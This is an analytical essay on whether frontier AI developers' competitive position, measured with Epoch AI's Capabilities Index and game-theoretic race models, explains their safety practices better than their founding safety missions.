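# Does a frontier AI developer's place in the race explain its safety practice better than its mission?

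## What race position is, and how it can be mistaken for the effect of a mission

A frontier developer is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are about eight, most of them American or Chinese. They compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power, and writers usually call this competition a race. Some founders said from the start that their firm's purpose was to make AI safe. Some firms also look more careful than their rivals because they test for longer, publish more about risks, or hold models back.

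The firms also differ in how well they are doing in the race, so those two facts don't by themselves show that the mission produces the care. A firm with a comfortable lead can delay a launch by a month and lose little, but a firm that is losing customers may feel that it can't wait a week. If the firms with safety missions are also the ones in front, their caution could come from being in front.

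Six of the best-known developers began as follows.

| Developer | Founded | Purpose declared at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014 | To solve intelligence, then use it to solve other problems |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 2013 | To advance AI through open research |
| OpenAI | 2015, as a nonprofit | To advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole |
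| Anthropic | 2021, by former OpenAI staff | To do safety research and build reliable, steerable AI |
| xAI | 2023 | To understand the true nature of the universe |
| DeepSeek | 2023, out of a Chinese hedge fund | To pursue artificial general intelligence through research |

Anthropic clearly has the kind of founding mission that matters here, which is to make AI safe. OpenAI is harder to classify because its founders worried openly about safety but declared a broader purpose. So only one or two frontier firms have a founding safety mission, depending on whether OpenAI counts, and that is very few for a comparison.

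Safety practice means what a firm observably does about risk, such as testing a model before release, publishing the results in a system card (the document that reports a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests), adding safeguards, and delaying or restricting models. It excludes mission statements and essays about the importance of safety, because counting them would make a firm with a safety mission score well on safety practice by definition.

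### Four things that position can mean

The simplest meaning of race position is rank, such as first or fifth. It can also mean a developer's distance from the firm ahead or from the firm behind. For the firm in first place, its lead is the distance to the second. Or it can mean whether a developer has been gaining or losing ground.

A firm's race position can mean its rank, its distance from rivals, or the direction it is moving, and these can give very different pictures. Two firms can each rank second, one just behind the leader and the other a year behind, and there is no reason to expect them to behave alike. A firm that has fallen from first to third is probably under different pressure from one that has climbed from fifth to third. Theories about racing also tend to depend on one particular meaning. The claim that leaders have room to be cautious is about the distance to the firm behind,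 while the claim that followers skimp on safety is about the distance to the firm ahead, and perhaps about direction too. Someone who records only rank could miss both effects.

### Measuring it

The most useful public measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers set for models, into one score. A single benchmark would not be enough for long, because models soon get nearly everything right on the easy ones and different models are tested on different benchmarks.

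Epoch's researchers described their way round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They then look for the values that best reproduce all the known results under this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a little extra capability raises the score a lot. Benchmarks can be linked when some of the same models take them. Suppose models A and B both take a hard test, and models B and C both take an easy one. B's two results can be used to relate the tests' difficulties, so one can compare A with C although they have no test in common.

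The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores a model only once it has at least four benchmark results. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete.

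Points can also be converted into time. According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days.

Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026 are enough to calculate position in all four senses. The table uses each developer's best public model and adds Moonshot and Alibaba, two Chinese firms that by then scored as well as most of the others. Distances are in index points.

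| Developer | Best score, Sept 2026 | To the firm ahead | To the firm behind | Best score, Sept 2025 (rank among the eight) | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | – | 0.8 | 144.4 (5th) | 18 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 150.0 (1st) | 12 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 140.6 (7th) | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 145.8 (3rd) | 11 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 144.8 (4th) | 12 |
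| xAI | 156.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 146.9 (2nd) | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 1.0 | under 0.1 | 142.0 (6th) | 13 |
| Meta | 155.2 | under 0.1 | 3.1 | 133.0 (8th) | 22 |

OpenAI and Moonshot were next to each other in rank but in very different positions. OpenAI was about three weeks behind the leader and nearly four months ahead of Moonshot, which was less than a week ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta gained more than any other developer but was still last. Anthropic rose from fifth to first, taking the lead in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that this was its first time in the lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

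The ranks from third place down are not very reliable, because only 2.2 points separate Moonshot from Meta and Epoch's 90% intervals extend about two points either side of each score. Even at the top, the interval for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) almost coincides with the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9). Epoch also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and suspects that this is more common with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot and DeepSeek are known for releasing such models, so they may be further behind than they appear.

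Since November 2026, Epoch has had a better way to express the doubt. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the index that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The curve in the new version's formula never quite reaches 100%, so perfect scores have to be adjusted to fit it. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objected that the results depend on that adjustment. This matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

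### A four-month lead that lasted eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress. The jump was also large by historical standards. Epoch's earlier trend line, extended to that week, gives a record of about 168, with about 174 as the top of its 90% range.

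On 17 November, Hong (2026) wrote in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that Astra matched Fable on it, so the four-month lead had lasted eight days.

The 4.3 months is the time that the public record, at its usual pace, takes to rise by five points. It does not measure how long one particular rival needs, since that rival may already have a nearly finished model. OpenAI obviously did not create GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

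Other measures produce different rankings for the same month. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed Fable 5.2 first on the testing firm's own index and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest-ranked model from any other firm. Mowshowitz put the gap between the top two at three points. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was poor at software engineering.

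Rank can depend on the subject tested, even within the ECI. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering while holding the overall record. Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166, and by 11 November Epoch's was 169. Epoch fits all its scores jointly, so old ones can shift as new results come in. A three-point shift equals more than two months of lead, which is large compared with the leads in question.

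### What public scores miss

On 8 November, the day before the launch, Anthropic already had a model five points better than any on the public list, but the public scores still showed OpenAI first and Anthropic behind it. Outsiders sometimes learn a little about such models before their release. On 7 November Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. That may or may not have been the model Anthropic launched two days later.

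Some models never appear in the public scores. In June 2026 Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos"-class model that it had made safe for general use, but it did not release the related Claude Mythos 5 to the public. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, independent testers therefore could not evaluate Mythos 5. Testers could evaluate Fable 5, but its safeguards passed requests to an older, weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted refusals and fallbacks on 9% of tasks.

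Public scores make it hard to relate a firm's race position to its safety practice, because withholding a model and adding safeguards are both safety practices that can lower the firm's score. A careful firm will therefore look further behind in the race than it is. If leaders are more careful, public scores will tend to understate the connection between position and safety practice.

Managers' own view of the race also matters, because they decide whether to delay a launch based on what they believe about their unreleased models and their rivals'. They know their own models but have to guess about their rivals', and the public index is only one source for that guess. Spending is another, at least for the direction of the race. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual growth in spending on computing at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

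### Confounders, mediators and eight invented firms

In statistical terms, race position might be a confounder or a mediator. A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, but the lighters don't cause it. Smoking is the confounder, because it leads people to carry lighters and also gives them cancer. A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces its effect. Smoking damages the DNA in lung cells and the damage leads to cancer, so the damage is a mediator and smoking is still a real cause of the cancer.

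The difference matters when we try to compare like with like. Comparing only smokers with other smokers correctly removes the apparent danger of lighters, but comparing only people with equally damaged lung cells makes smoking look much safer than it is.

In an invented example, four AI firms are leaders and four are followers. Leaders score 70 on safety practice and followers score 40. Mission has no effect on any firm's score. Four of the eight firms have a safety brand, and three of those happen to be leaders.

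| | Leaders (score 70) | Followers (score 40) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four safety-branded firms | 3 | 1 | 62.5 |
| Four other firms | 1 | 3 | 47.5 |

The branded firms average (3 × 70 + 40) ÷ 4 = 62.5, and the others average (70 + 3 × 40) ÷ 4 = 47.5. Position alone produces this 15-point gap in favour of the safety brand. The gap is zero when leaders are compared with leaders, or followers with followers. In general, the false gap equals the difference in the share of firms that lead (here 75% minus 25%) times the difference that leading makes (here 30 points). If three of the four branded firms had been followers and three of the four others leaders, the safety brand would have looked harmful.

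A line-up like this could arise by chance. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight firms are the leaders, and in 17 of them at least three leaders are safety-branded. So even if mission and position were unrelated, the safety-branded firms would come out at least 15 points ahead about 24% of the time.

The table would look the same if position were a mediator, for instance because a safety mission attracts the researchers who put a firm in front. In that case, the 15 points would be a real effect of the mission.

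What makes the question answerable at all is that position changes and a founding mission does not. Anthropic declared its purpose in 2021 and has since been both fifth and first. If its practice changed along with its rank, that counts for position, and if it stayed the same, that counts for mission. People who have thought about this hold roughly four views:

- A large lead makes caution affordable, because a firm that is well ahead can spend extra weeks on testing and still launch first.
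- Firms that are behind cut corners to catch up, because each week of testing is another week in which customers go to the leader.
- Mission predicts practice whatever the position, so a firm with a safety mission stays careful even when it is losing.
- Mission and position work together, with the mission shaping a firm's safety framework (its published rules on which safeguards it requires at which level of capability) and the position deciding how much it costs to keep to those rules.

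## The view that a large lead makes caution affordable

Testing a model for safety takes weeks, and safeguards may make the model slower or less useful. A firm that is far ahead can accept both drawbacks and still be in front. On this view, careful firms are careful mostly because they have a large lead, and they would become less careful if it shrank.

The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined several projects close to building a very powerful AI, with large benefits for whoever finishes first. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, describes the danger as a "race dynamic" in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom proposed that the projects collaborate. But a project too far ahead to be caught isn't really in a race, so it should face little of this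 pressure even without collaborating.

### What a lead can buy

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) is about whether developers should share their algorithms and code. Bostrom expected sharing to bring developers closer together in capability, which would make it harder for the leader to be careful.

A leader in a close race has no time to stop for safety work. Engineers may be able to invent or install some safety mechanisms only once the rest of the system is highly developed. Bostrom supposed that this late work takes six months. A developer with a longer lead than that can stop, do the work and still finish first. In a close race, a developer that stops lets a less careful one overtake it, and may lose its influence over what happens afterwards.

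A leader in a tight race also can't accept a safety method that handicaps its AI. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big enough lead could accept the slower system for a while. In that time, its researchers might find a safety method without the handicap, or the developer might help arrange worldwide coordination to keep the unsafe kind off the market permanently.

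Bostrom also worried about the number of rivals, since only one of them has to be reckless. For example, if each rival independently had a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two rivals and 52% with seven. The leader among the eight developers ranked earlier has seven rivals.

Recent leads are small by Bostrom's standard of six months. In November 2026, Anthropic led by about 4.3 months and held that lead for eight days. A lead of a few months could still leave time for some extra weeks of testing, which an ordinary launch is more likely to need than a six-month halt.

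### How much safety a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

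Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, its enmity, is how much the team loses by not being the winner. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The units can be read as time. A team that drops every precaution adds exactly 1 to its score. If that would save a firm ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months and a lead of 0.05 is about two weeks.

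Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is D ahead of the follower. The leader picks a safety level s, and the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects to get s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To win from D behind, it has to set its own safety just below s − D, and it then expects to get almost s − D.

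Undercutting pays when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. So the leader can go up to D/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut, and no further. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can choose total safety:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and D/e

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it undercuts, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the follower would have expected 0.3 from accepting defeat and 0.4 from undercutting, so it would have undercut and won. With a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety is only 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%. At this enmity, the leader chooses total safety only if its lead is at least 0.5, or five months in the ten-month example.

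In this model, a disaster ruins the leader too, so the leader would choose total safety if it could do so and still win.

These figures are also the leader's best case. The paper's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its choice alone, and the game has other equilibria that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. A follower that is going to lose anyway is no worse off if it drops all its precautions. If it does, the leader can win only with a safety level no higher than its lead, D, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

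### More teams and better information

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters a lot and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. With n teams, the average gap between the best and second best is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams narrows the average lead.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

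| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, adding teams always increases the danger. The only case in the table where it doesn't is when teams know only their own capability and μ is 4. In that case only a weak team takes risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

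In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If teams know everyone's capability and the race is close, a small cut in precautions can turn certain defeat into certain victory. The same cut only slightly improves the odds of a team that knows nothing. Knowing only one's own capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on μ and on enmity. If the model is roughly right, a public ranking such as Epoch's may sometimes make a close race more dangerous by showing every firm how close it is.

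Experiments with people suggest the same thing. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. Fewer than 10% of subjects played it in the first rounds of the most competitive tournament. Subjects took significantly less risk when the experimenters reduced the number of contestants or stopped telling subjects what the winners had done. *Peer Information and Risk-Taking under Competitive and Non-Competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) found that people who saw their peers' strategies and scores took more risk under competitive pay, with no similar effect under non-competitive pay.

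Eriksen and Kvaløy's subjects, however, were making a mistake, while the teams in the model cut safety because doing so is in their interest. If managers behave like the subjects, competition could lower safety even where, under the model, they would not benefit from cutting it.

### Whose enmity counts

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and only noted that it could differ between teams. Their paper doesn't work out that case, but doing so needs no new mathematics. The e in D/e comes from the follower's choice between accepting defeat and undercutting, so it is the follower's enmity, and the leader's own enmity does not enter the ratio.

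| Lead | Leader's enmity | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |

A leader with no hostility toward anyone is exactly as unsafe as one that hates its rival. Fearing disaster more than other firms do doesn't make the leader safer, because it already wants as much safety as the follower will allow. But if the follower fears disaster more, valuing it at −1 instead of 0, the limit on the leader's safety doubles from D/e to 2D/e.

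So a leader's good intentions add little safety in this model, and a safety mission would do more good in the firm behind. When there are several followers, each sets a limit on the leader's safety level, and the leader has to stay within the lowest. Suppose the second firm is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and the third is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The second firm would limit the leader to a safety level of 0.8, but the third limits it to 0.3.

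Some evidence suggests that enmity changes how people compete. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports that American football teams took more risks against rivals than against other teams, and that rivalry also increased risk-taking in a laboratory experiment with face-to-face competition. But a football team faces one opponent at a time, and that opponent doesn't share the damage when a risk goes wrong.

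In the model, a well-meaning leader can also stand aside. If it could bind itself to total safety, the follower could win with a safety level just below 1 − D. With a lead of 0.05, that level is almost 0.95, compared with 0.1 if the leader competes to stay in front. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2018, saying it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and would help it instead.

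However, the leader will be tempted to break its promise. Once the follower has settled on 0.95, the leader can win by cutting its own precautions very slightly. A follower that expects this will cut its own precautions further, which restarts the race.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed how much trust firms need before they can rely on each other's care. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. If p is the probability that a rival develops its AI responsibly, a firm should do the same when

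p·A + (1 − p)·B > p·C + (1 − p)·D′

Here A is what the firm gets if both are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone cuts corners, and D′ if both cut corners. Askell and colleagues argue that a close race raises C. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 6, B is 0 and D′ is 2. If C is 5, the firm should be careful whenever it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be. If a close race raises C to 8, the firm should cut corners even if it is certain its rival will be careful.

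### Drivers with rivals close behind

Stock-car racing offers a more direct test of pressure from behind. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) modelled the probability that a driver crashes in a race, using data from NASCAR's Winston Cup Series from 1990 through 2003. They distinguished crowding from below, the number of competitors who could overtake a driver in the ranking, from crowding from above, which reflects the driver's own chance to move up.

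Drivers crashed more often when nearby lower-ranked drivers were more of a threat to their position. This crowding from below had a larger effect than crowding from above. Its effect was greatest when the ranking changed little from race to race, perhaps because a stable ranking focuses drivers' attention on those ranked next to them.

This is good evidence that a narrow lead can make a competitor take risks. It also suggests that a firm's distance from the rival behind it may matter more than its distance from the one ahead, which favours this view over the view that followers are the ones who cut corners. But the ranking of AI developers is unstable. Anthropic went from fifth to first within a year, so crowding may have a weaker effect among them.

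The comparison between drivers and AI firms has other problems. Drivers who are close in the ranking are probably about equally fast, so they may collide just because they are close together on the track. A driver who crashes also suffers much of the harm himself, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people, so an AI firm could be more reckless than a driver under the same pressure.

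Fund managers also compete for rank. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models a contest over several periods in which every fund begins by taking as much risk as it can. In the final period, the leader should reduce its risk if and only if its lead is large enough, and data on mutual funds support this. The threshold resembles the one in the race model, where total safety requires a lead of at least e.

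However, cutting risk helps a leading fund stay in first place, while delaying a model puts an AI developer's lead in danger. The study therefore supports the claim that the size of a lead changes behaviour, but gives less support to the claim that leaders will give up some of their lead for safety.

### When customers reward safety

All the race model's results follow from subtracting s from c, which means each precaution slows a team down. Precautions also benefit the team, because a safer AI is more likely to work once the team has won. *Superintelligence 28* points out that nobody would take precautions if they only slowed teams down. But in the model, the benefit comes only after the race, so it never helps a team win.

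The same guide includes an objection from Miles Brundage, who later wrote the 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield. He doubted that safety and capability were so separate. Customers might prefer ethical firms, and an AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. The best firms would then invest in safety partly out of self-interest.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include this in their model, but its effect is easy to work out. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a firm's score by only k units, because customers make up the rest. The leader's limit becomes D/(ke). If k is one half, a lead of 0.05 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, every firm can choose total safety, and its place in the race stops mattering.

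Askell and colleagues describe when a market rewards safety in this way. Firms have to know how safe their products are. Customers have to be able to find out too, either before release or from the harm products do afterwards, and they have to care enough to pay less for an unsafe product or refuse it. Unsafe firms then lose sales and reputation. Lawsuits and regulation add to the cost, and Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

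They expected all these incentives to be weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex neural network, and even its developers find its failures hard to predict. Many of the people harmed aren't customers. If a court buys biased software to assess defendants, for example, the defendants suffer more than the court does. A very large disaster could cost more than the firm can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully deter the firm. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and firms can move to another country.

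The market probably rewards safety that customers notice, such as a model that doesn't delete their files. It rewards preventing a rare catastrophe much less. The trade-off in the race model is therefore more realistic for the precautions that matter most in Bostrom's argument.

A very large lead could even weaken a firm's commercial incentive to make its products safe. Askell and colleagues note that a firm able to keep out all competitors would probably have less of this incentive, though it would still have some. Such a firm could be very cautious, but fewer customers would threaten to leave if it were not, so its owners' motives other than profit would matter more. Askell and colleagues assume that firms care only about profit, but they call this a worst case and don't find it plausible.

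### A race with no finish line

In the race model one firm wins permanently, but in practice the second firm to release an AI system still has customers and may benefit from the first firm's mistakes. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of coming later, including free use of the leader's research, a better idea of what the market wants and more certainty about regulation. They admit that being first may bring little advantage in AI, and present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which the advantage is at least moderate.

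If a developer loses little by coming second, enmity is low. When the follower's enmity is 0.05 or less, a lead of 0.05 is enough for total safety. Nearly every leader would then be far enough ahead to be careful, so the size of its lead would explain little about its safety practice.

Askell and colleagues also consider a perpetual race, in which firms keep trying to stay ahead with no finish line. They expect a large gap to reduce the leader's incentive to trade safety for speed here too. But the leader has to use some of its lead for caution on every model. A firm that is four months ahead and spends one extra month on each release has used up its lead after four releases, unless it develops faster than its rivals or they also take the extra month. Bostrom's plan of saving a lead for the critical moment makes more sense if there is such a moment and the leader can recognise it.

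### When a firm misjudges its lead

The leader in the full-information model knows how far ahead it is, whereas real managers have to guess. In the model, overestimating the lead and underestimating it have unequal effects. If enmity is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.2, but the leader believes its lead is only 0.05, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 when it could have chosen 0.4. It then wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

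Suppose the true lead is 0.05 but the leader believes it is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a follower that knows the true lead wins by choosing just below 0.35. The leader loses because it is overconfident, but the outcome is safer than the 0.1 that an accurate estimate would have produced. In a related result for tournaments in general, Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, found that players who overestimate their own ability may choose less risky strategies than rational players do.

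The lead that an AI developer's managers believe they have should therefore predict its safety practice better than its lead in the public scores. A firm that fears a rival has a secret model may cut its testing short even when it is well ahead in those scores.

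## The view that firms that are behind cut corners to catch up

A firm that is behind will probably lose if it carries on as it is, so it has more reason to try something different than the leader, which will probably stay in front without changing anything. Releasing a model with less testing is one of the easier things to try. On this view, the firms that are behind are the least careful, whatever their founders intended.

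The argument looks strongest for a small firm that is falling further behind. It may never win back the customers who leave while it tests a model. It has fewer users to upset and less reputation to damage if a model misbehaves. It has also had less time to learn how models that capable go wrong, so the same amount of testing would probably leave more risk. This fits a start-up better than it fits Google or Meta, which were behind in September 2026 but have billions of users of other products to lose.

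### When a bad plan is the best one

Suppose a leader will finish a round of development with a score of 10. A follower's ordinary plan gives it an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 5, so it has about a two-thirds chance of scoring between −5 and 5. To win, it has to score more than two standard deviations above its average, which has a 2.3% chance of happening.

The follower could gamble on a plan with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 10. This plan is worse on average, but a score of 10 is now only 1.2 standard deviations away, so the chance of winning rises to 11.5%. The gamble also produces many more terrible results, but the follower doesn't mind them because losing by 30 is no worse for it than losing by 10.

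If a firm is level with its rival, the same gamble lowers its chance of winning from 50% to about 42%. A firm that is D points behind should gamble when (D + 2)/10 is less than D/5, that is, when D is more than 2.

Economists have found the same pattern in models of races that last many rounds. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, studied players who can change how much their relative position varies but not its average. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. When neither is far ahead, both may take risks, including the leader.

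A follower can also gamble by taking a different approach from the leader. If it copies the leader, the two will tend to succeed and fail together, and it will stay behind. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, showed that a follower may therefore choose a less promising path just because the leader isn't on it. Because that path is worse on average, the leader tends to get further ahead. For an AI firm, a different approach might mean publishing a model's weights when the leader keeps its own private, or selling a model that refuses fewer requests.

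### Whether skipping safety work is a gamble

A gamble of this kind offers a small chance of a large gain. A firm that skips a month of testing instead almost certainly saves a month and accepts a small chance of a large loss, such as a scandal or a model it has to withdraw.

The table below shows the chance that a firm in each of five positions beats a rival with a fixed score under each of these options. The simple shortcut adds 3 points to the firm's average score. The risky shortcut adds 3 points nine times in ten and subtracts 20 points one time in ten.

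| Position | Ordinary plan | Gamble | Simple shortcut | Risky shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 behind | 2.3% | 11.5% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| 3 behind | 27.4% | 30.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Level | 50.0% | 42.1% | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| 3 ahead | 72.6% | 54.0% | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| 10 ahead | 97.7% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 89.8% |

The gamble helps only firms that are behind, while the simple shortcut helps every firm, and nearly level firms most. The risky shortcut is probably the closest to real safety work. It raises the chances of every firm except one with a 10-point lead, and a leader should start to avoid it once its lead is a little over 5 points.

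Being behind adds to the temptation to cut corners. The risky shortcut gives a firm 3 points behind an extra 18 percentage points, but it still gives a firm with a narrow lead of 3 points an extra 7. These figures are at least as good evidence that a large lead lets firms be cautious as they are that followers are the careless ones.

Skipping a month of tests also gains a firm at most a month. That could close a three-week gap but not a six-month one, so the firm further behind has less to gain.

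Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, covered both kinds of risk in one model. Two competitors pay a running cost to stay in a race, and only the one in front can win at any given moment. Each can make steady progress or take a risky move. The follower takes the risky move however poor its average return is, for as long as it stays in the race. What the leader does depends on that return:

- If the risky move is no faster on average than steady progress, the leader never takes it while it is ahead.
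- If the move is a little faster on average, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to giving up, because a bit more progress might drive the follower out.
- If the move is much faster relative to its risk, the leader always takes it too.

Skipping tests normally makes a firm faster on average, so Liu's model predicts that leaders will sometimes do it as well.

### When a follower gives up

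The older theory of patent races is more reassuring, because it finds that a follower may simply stop competing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, considered two firms whose chance of discovery grows with their experience. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both firms'.

The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point at which carrying on is profitable even against a rival. After that it will never quit, so the later firm would have to leave or lose money. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the later firm leaves at the beginning, even if it is only slightly behind and has almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

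This holds only if the follower can't jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues also modelled races in which it can, either because research has separate stages or because firms learn late about each other's progress. In these races, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and a follower drops out only if it falls far enough behind.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In a thesis chapter of the same name, Vickers explains that the loser knows the winner would outdo any reasonable effort it made, so the winner can go to the finish at its own pace. How far ahead the winner must be to do this depends on how much each side wants the prize, how good each is at research and how patient each is. A firm that wants the prize badly enough can therefore have the upper hand even when it is further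 from the finish.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap gets smaller. If AI firms behaved like this, close races would be the most dangerous. A distant follower would not bother to cut corners, and the leader would have time for as much testing as it liked.

Frontier developers that are behind show little sign of giving up. Meta was more than a year behind the leader in September 2025, but it gained more points over the next 12 months than any other developer. Its managers had good reasons to continue, because a firm can jump ahead in this race, as Anthropic did, and second place still brings in money.

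A larger prize also keeps followers taking risks from further behind. In Liu's model, the gap at which a follower gives up grows without limit as the prize grows. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), when the market exceeds a certain size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

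### Laggards that are close enough to win

In the patent models, a firm that fails loses only its own money. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race between two states in which a failure can harm both. Each state's technical knowledge grows randomly over time. At any point, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

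The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e and a disaster gives both −1, so e is again the enmity between them. A simplified calculation shows how enmity and the size of the gap interact. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Winning spares it a loss of e, while a disaster costs it a further 1 − e. Deploying therefore pays when

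w·e > d·(1 − e)

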